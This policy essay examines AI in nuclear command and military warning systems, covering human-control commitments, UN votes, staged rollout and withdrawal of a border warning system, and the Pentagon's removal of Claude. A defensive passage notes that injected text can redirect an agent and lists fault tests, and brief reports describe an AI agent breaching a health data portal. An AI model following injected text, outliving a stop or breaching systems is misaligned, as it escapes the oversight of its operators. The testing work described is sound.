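Lowther and McGiffin could cite Perimeter as a precedent, a system the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the high command could activate the system in a crisis by sending a signal. Duty officers in a deep bunker then monitored whether they had lost contact with the leadership and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both had happened, the officers would launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

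Perimeter's designers considered a version with no people in it, but the Soviet Union did not adopt that version. Perimeter is therefore a weaker precedent for automated launch than its nickname, the Dead Hand, suggests. It also relied on detecting explosions, which are far harder to mistake than dots on a radar screen. A system built to respond faster as warning times shrink would have to act on warning alone.

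Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, thought the system made war less likely. A leader who feared losing the chance to retaliate could activate it and wait, instead of launching at once. This serious argument supports any arrangement that lets leaders wait, such as keeping nuclear missiles on submarines.

But during a crisis, an accidental explosion and a broken communications link might together have met Perimeter's conditions without any attack. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not deter anyone. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service.

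### When a human decides on what a machine supplies

Perimeter's command rockets could not launch without the officers in its bunker, so humans would have made the decision. But the officers would have known almost nothing beyond what three indicators showed. To refuse, they would have had to trust their own doubts over the equipment, with nobody left to call.

A president could end up in a similar position. Suppose one AI system sorts the satellite data, another judges that an attack is under way, and a third writes the briefing and ranks three responses. The president reads the briefing and chooses the top-ranked response. This keeps a promise that only humans will decide, but if the president follows every briefing marked "high confidence", the chance of a mistaken launch depends almost entirely on how often the software is wrong but reports high confidence.

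El Heraldo de Saltillo's *La ONU advierte sobre el riesgo de una “guerra dirigida por máquinas”* (2026) quotes Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warning that the room for human judgement is already narrowing, "even in the nuclear field". He gave no measurements, and secrecy would make them hard to obtain.

A more useful rule would specify where the president's information comes from. At least one person in the conference should have examined sensor data that no AI has processed, and should have the right to speak to the president directly. A drill like the border ministry's, with a false attack fed into the AI, would show whether that person's objection reaches the president in time.

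### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, quotes these words and an older, broader commitment by France and the United Kingdom. Those two countries promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The United States has made this broader commitment jointly with them.

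The word "informing" makes a large difference. In the example of the three AI systems, the president's choice is enough to satisfy the Biden–Xi wording. The broader wording also requires people to control the warning and the briefing, though a government could claim that an officer who glances at the briefing is "involved". An American diplomat repeated the broader wording in October 2025, but in February 2026 a senior American defence official used the narrower version, telling the *Washington Post* only that a human remained in the loop on decisions whether to use nuclear weapons. The official may just have been describing the same policy more briefly.

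The General Assembly adopted its resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of the whole command and communications system. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The resolution isn't binding and doesn't create inspections.

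The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with* reports that India's representative, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". Like the Biden–Xi statement, India's position does not address AI's role in informing that decision.

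On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They explicitly mentioned early-warning systems, which most of the other texts don't. But all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

| Commitment or call | What people must control | Does it bind a nuclear-armed state? |
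|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Politically: China and the United States |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Politically: all three |
| General Assembly, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | No |
| India, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Politically: India |
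| Parties to the ban treaty, 2026 | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in command and early warning | No |

### Why nuclear-armed states voted no

The United Nations lists nine votes against the resolution: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it abstained, even though the resolution quoted a promise China had made.

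In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave one specific reason for voting against the resolution, that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their commitment to human control. Their complaint has some basis, because the text mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification, not for better warning. But it hardly explains their votes, since Australia also wanted more balance and voted in favour.

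The three countries may have had other concerns. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, saying that resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" for the technology. It did not give that reason for its vote on the nuclear resolution.

Russia objected more fundamentally. Its delegate said that states should discuss AI in nuclear forces together with the wider strategic balance, and that the discussion should be mainly among nuclear-armed states, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He also called the resolution premature because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means.

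He was right that the resolution defines neither term, so a state could claim that very different arrangements comply. But states could agree that no software may launch a nuclear weapon even if they haven't settled what counts as AI. Leaving the subject to nuclear-armed states would also exclude countries that a nuclear war would harm.

Mexico, which proposed the resolution, is still pressing the issue. La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) quotes its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, as saying that AI must never decide to use any weapon of mass destruction. The prospects for a wider agreement are poor. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reports that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members include five nuclear-armed states, ended in May without consensus. ORF's *The UNGA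 Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also says that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the resolution can achieve.

### Whether anyone can check

None of these commitments includes a way to verify it. As with military plans, inspectors could not tell whether AI had produced what officers see on their screens. A state can also keep a nuclear command system hidden for years. Perimeter had been in service for more than eight years before the American specialist Bruce Blair described it to the public in 1993.

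The promise not to let software launch weapons may hold anyway, because few leaders want to give up that power. The promises about warning and briefing are easier to break, because a government could do it gradually through successive software updates, perhaps without noticing. Publishing the rules for each step would help officers and legislators see when practice departed from them. In its resolution, the Assembly asks nuclear-armed states to publish such policies, and states could do this without revealing how their sensors work.

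Governments can also reduce the pressure to automate by making their weapons slower to use, a change that is easier to verify than limits on software. For years India has proposed a separate resolution that calls on states to take nuclear weapons off high alert. If a state stored its warheads apart from its land-based missiles, inspectors could confirm it, much as American and Russian inspectors used to count the warheads on each other's missiles. People would then have hours or days to discover that an alarm was false. In a crisis, however, each side might race to put its warheads back, so the arrangement would work best for states that could still retaliate from submarines if they lost that race.

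## Introduce a role in stages and keep the means to withdraw it

Outside nuclear command, a government can usually give an AI system a little work, see how it does, and then decide whether to give it more. Suppose the border ministry begins with a modest role, a system that warns of border clashes, meaning incidents in which the two sides' soldiers or guards fire at each other. Every three days, the system estimates the chance of a clash over the next three days on each of ten stretches of border, and it issues a warning if the chance exceeds 30%. That makes about 1,200 forecasts a year. About 30 clashes happen in a typical year (all these numbers are invented), so the ministry will learn much more from the results than from waiting for a war.

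### Silent running, display and recommendation

In the first stage, silent running, the system works on live data but stores its forecasts where the duty officers can't see them, and the officers keep issuing their own warnings. This stage should last at least a year, so that the record covers winter, the harvest and the neighbour's annual exercises.

In the display stage, analysts see each AI forecast after writing down their own. On one forecasting day in five, chosen at random, the ministry hides the AI forecasts. This keeps the analysts in practice and lets the ministry measure how well they do alone. Only about six clashes a year will fall in the periods the hidden forecasts cover, so a modest difference between the analysts' performance with and without the AI forecasts will take years to detect.

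In the recommendation stage, the system may also propose a response. It may suggest telephoning the neighbour's border commander, asking international observers to visit, warning nearby villages, or waiting, but it may not suggest calling up reserves.

| Stage | What to record | What allows the next step | What sends the role back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Each forecast with its time, data and model version; the officers' own warnings; what happened | Over a full year, the system catches at least as many clashes as the officers, with no more false alarms | A fault that would have hidden a clash; the supplier has to repair it and the year starts again |
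| Display | The analyst's view before and after seeing the forecast; other sources checked; minutes spent | Analysts do better than they did alone, and reject most of the errors planted to test them | Analysts do worse than before, or stop checking other sources |
| Recommendation | The proposal; the officer's choice and reasons; the neighbour's reaction | A separate decision for every new power or stretch of border | Officers approve bad proposals planted as a test, or a needless step alarms the neighbour |

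The ministry should write exact figures into the last two columns before it starts. Neither popularity with staff nor the passing of a year is a reason to widen the role. Any addition, such as a new stretch of border, goes through silent running first while the rest of the role continues. Making one change at a time helps the ministry find the cause if results get worse.

CSET recommends sharing performance figures with data scientists and operations analysts. Some of them should work outside the crisis centre, where they have less reason to defend the system.

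### How many trials are enough

By the rule of three, about 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%, and about 3,000 show that it is under 0.1%. Showing a rate under 1% takes about 470 trials if there is one failure and about 630 if there are two. The ministry should fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, or it may be tempted to keep testing until it gets a lucky run.

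How long this takes depends on what counts as a trial. If the failure is a crash or a corrupted forecast, each forecast is a trial, so 300 trials take three months and 3,000 take two and a half years. But the ten forecasts made on one day share a data feed, and a broken feed would spoil them all, so 300 forecasts count as only 30 trials for that fault.

To measure how often the system misses a clash, the ministry can use only the 30 or so clashes that happen each year. Testing the system on 300 clashes would take ten years, and testing it on 3,000 would take a century. Hardly any warning system will miss fewer than 1% of clashes anyway, so the ministry should compare the system's miss rate with its analysts' instead of demanding a 1% miss rate.

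Wars are too rare to provide many trials. If the ministry's files cover five real attacks and the system detects all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, because a system that missed 45% of attacks would detect five in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The ministry can't reasonably wait for more attacks to improve the estimate.

Exercises can supply some of the missing trials. The ministry can feed 300 invented attacks into the system in a few weeks and learn whether the warning reaches the night officer, whether the officer can reach the minister, and what happens when a data feed fails. It can also practise events that have never happened on this border. But the neighbour in an exercise does only what the exercise's designers thought of, and the officers know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Software that simulates the neighbour doesn't solve this. Probasco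 and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. A perfect score on 300 invented attacks shows that the system rarely fails on attacks of the kind its testers imagined. The ministry still has to guess how the system would do in a real attack, so it has good reason to limit the consequences of guessing wrong.

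### Signs of trouble

Once analysts can see the forecasts, their rate of agreement with the system is worth watching. Suppose they agreed with 80% of its yes-or-no warnings in the first month and 97% a year later, while the system was right 85% of the time throughout. The analysts now disagree with only 3% of its answers, although 15% are wrong, so they must be accepting at least 12 of every 15 errors. Higher agreement might be healthy if the system had become more accurate, so the ministry needs to know both the agreement rate and the system's accuracy.

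A fall in independent checks may show up sooner. The ministry can count how often analysts open the original images or call a border post before endorsing a warning. If they go from checking nine warnings in ten to four in ten, they have begun to rely on the system, even if they say otherwise in a survey.

Accuracy may also fall after the supplier updates the model, and this would take a long time to notice in live results. If the old version caught 90% of clashes and the new one catches 80%, the ministry should expect it to catch 24 a year instead of 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ministry should therefore test each new version on 300 stored clashes, where the same decline would mean catching about 240 instead of 270 and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

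However, stored cases can't reveal a change in the neighbour's conduct. Probasco and colleagues recall that models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They add that users can't always see such a decline. On the border, the neighbour might start sending drones instead of patrols, or stop using radios. The ministry can look for unfamiliar data without waiting for the system to miss a clash. If days without radio traffic rise from one in twenty to eight in twenty, the system should stop making recommendations until analysts know why.

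### Keep exercises out of live reporting

The ministry will train its officers with invented clashes, and one of these could end up in the real records. An officer might then act on it, as in the 1979 alarm. It could also raise the forecasts for the stretch of border where it was set for months, because past violence is the strongest predictor of future violence in most conflict forecasting models.

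Armed forces are already using AI in exercises. Eurasia Review describes a September event where NATO staff used an AI tool to write exercise material. It also describes a US Army test of AI planning tools with British and Polish partners, reported in October. The army did not report any leak of exercise data. The article proposes that every invented event carry a record of its origin when it is summarised, exported or exchanged between countries. Training software should have its own access rights, which expire and can't authorise real tasks. Writing "exercise only" in an AI agent's instructions is not enough, because text that the agent reads later can redirect it. The receiving system has to enforce the limit.

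The article also suggests deliberate faults to test these barriers. For the ministry, a test might go as follows:

1. Remove the exercise label from an invented clash.
2. Insert a report that contradicts it.
3. Send last month's briefing again as if it were new.
4. Send an invented request towards the live system that alerts border posts.

Once the border posts have been warned, the testers record what the software blocked, what reached an officer, and how long the staff took to regain control. They should also check whether any task kept running after they stopped the agent that started it. These controls limit only what the exercise can set in motion outside itself, so designers can still make the invented enemy as surprising as they like, though some commanders will object that the controls make exercises slow and artificial.

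### Rehearse the withdrawal

Moving a role back a stage can be hard in practice, because analysts may have forgotten how to work without the forecasts, and other offices may have come to rely on them without telling anyone. The ministry should keep a list of every report, spreadsheet and automatic message that uses the system's output.

Each analyst could work one shift a month without the system, using the border posts' reports and the original images. The head of the crisis centre should also switch the system off for several days twice a year, without notice. The analysts pass this drill if their warnings are still on time and about as accurate as they were before the ministry introduced the system. If they fail, the ministry has become dependent on it and should narrow the system's role until the analysts' performance recovers.

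A second supplier gives some protection, provided its system is already in silent running beside the first. The ministry will then have a record of the second system's errors on this border and won't have to start testing it during a crisis. Running both systems may nearly double the cost of the software. It also achieves little if both suppliers use the same language model, so the contract should require them to name the model they use.

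### What removing Claude cost the Pentagon

The Pentagon has carried out the largest known withdrawal of this kind. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defence Secretary Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use.

In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A Reuters report that month, carried in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), described the switch as staff and contractors saw it. Some employees had gone back to searching large data sets by hand in Excel. Palantir would have to rebuild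 parts of Maven, whose workflows used Anthropic's coding tool. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff were deliberately slow to comply, and one official at another agency was delaying, hoping the two sides would settle.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave a more favourable account in September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that about 90% of the work had moved, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. A later BBC report, reposted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, contradicts his account of Maven. It cites people familiar with the matter, who said that Claude was still part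 of Maven, and in use in operations against Iran, a week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The announcement came after the court ruling of 25 September, at least seven months after the order.

Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the decision, including officials who supported it and users who had lost a tool they liked. Nobody has published error rates from before and after the change. The Pentagon was evidently able to replace the model faster than Saunders expected, but it's unclear whether it found a quicker way to certify the new systems or tested them less.

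The Pentagon also had an advantage that the border ministry might lack, because Claude kept working while the department looked for a replacement. If the ministry withdraws its system because an enemy has corrupted the data, it can't keep using that system for another seven months. Michael said it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute.

### The US–China incident channel

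A failure in one state's system can also alarm another state, so governments need a way to explain what happened. China and the United States held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI near San Francisco in 2023 and began follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation in Switzerland treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Interest in an emergency channel revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

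On 25 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The main difference is that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

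Neither statement defines an incident. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what might count as one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems in either country. This is realistic, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks that use AI, and wants the two leaders to hear quickly of anything that affects nuclear command. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would need technical staff.

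Progress since then has been modest. On about 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced the next day. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. None of these accounts reports that the channel has opened.

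As announced, the channel would probably not cover a border clash, and it might not cover a false warning from military software. The border ministry could make a more specific agreement with its neighbour. If a false alarm from the system leads to a step the neighbour can see, such as a sudden evacuation of villages, the duty officer would call within 30 minutes to say that the alarm was false and when the villagers will return.

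The ministry has good reason to limit what it tells the neighbour, because a message that the warning system has failed would also reveal the best night for an attack. The officer can explain the visible step without describing the fault. The neighbour may still suspect a trick, but is more likely to believe the call if earlier ones proved true. Regular test calls would also help, because a message is useless if it doesn't reach the right people, as happened in Russia with Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch.

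### When war overrides the stages

One objection to this approach is that no minister will wait a year for silent running while soldiers are dying. The Pentagon's experience supports this. If the BBC's sources are right, it kept using Claude because of a war, even after the defence secretary had ordered its removal. A need that strong could just as easily lead a ministry to use an untested system. An enemy may also attack before the ministry has finished the stages, and a rule gives little protection if everybody expects to break it.

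War makes some of the waiting unnecessary. If clashes rise from 30 a year to ten a day, the ministry will have 300 in a month, as many as in ten years of peace. It can learn quickly from them if somebody records the forecasts and results. But the evidence will apply to the war as it was fought that month, and the enemy may change its methods in the next.

The ministry can therefore write a wartime version of the stages while still at peace. Silent running might shrink from a year to two weeks, and the display stage to a month. Some safeguards take so little time that they should stay: analysts form their own view before seeing the system's, one source of information bypasses the system, and an officer can switch it off. Permission to move faster would expire after 30 days unless the minister renewed it in writing, with the latest error figures attached.

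A determined minister could ignore this too, but a minister under pressure is more likely to follow a short procedure that staff have practised than to accept a plain refusal. CSET warns that organisations rely too heavily on decision support in extreme situations, when they are willing to take more risk. On the first night of a war, a ministry will probably use whichever system its staff already know, so it matters a great deal whether they spent the previous year recording its mistakes.
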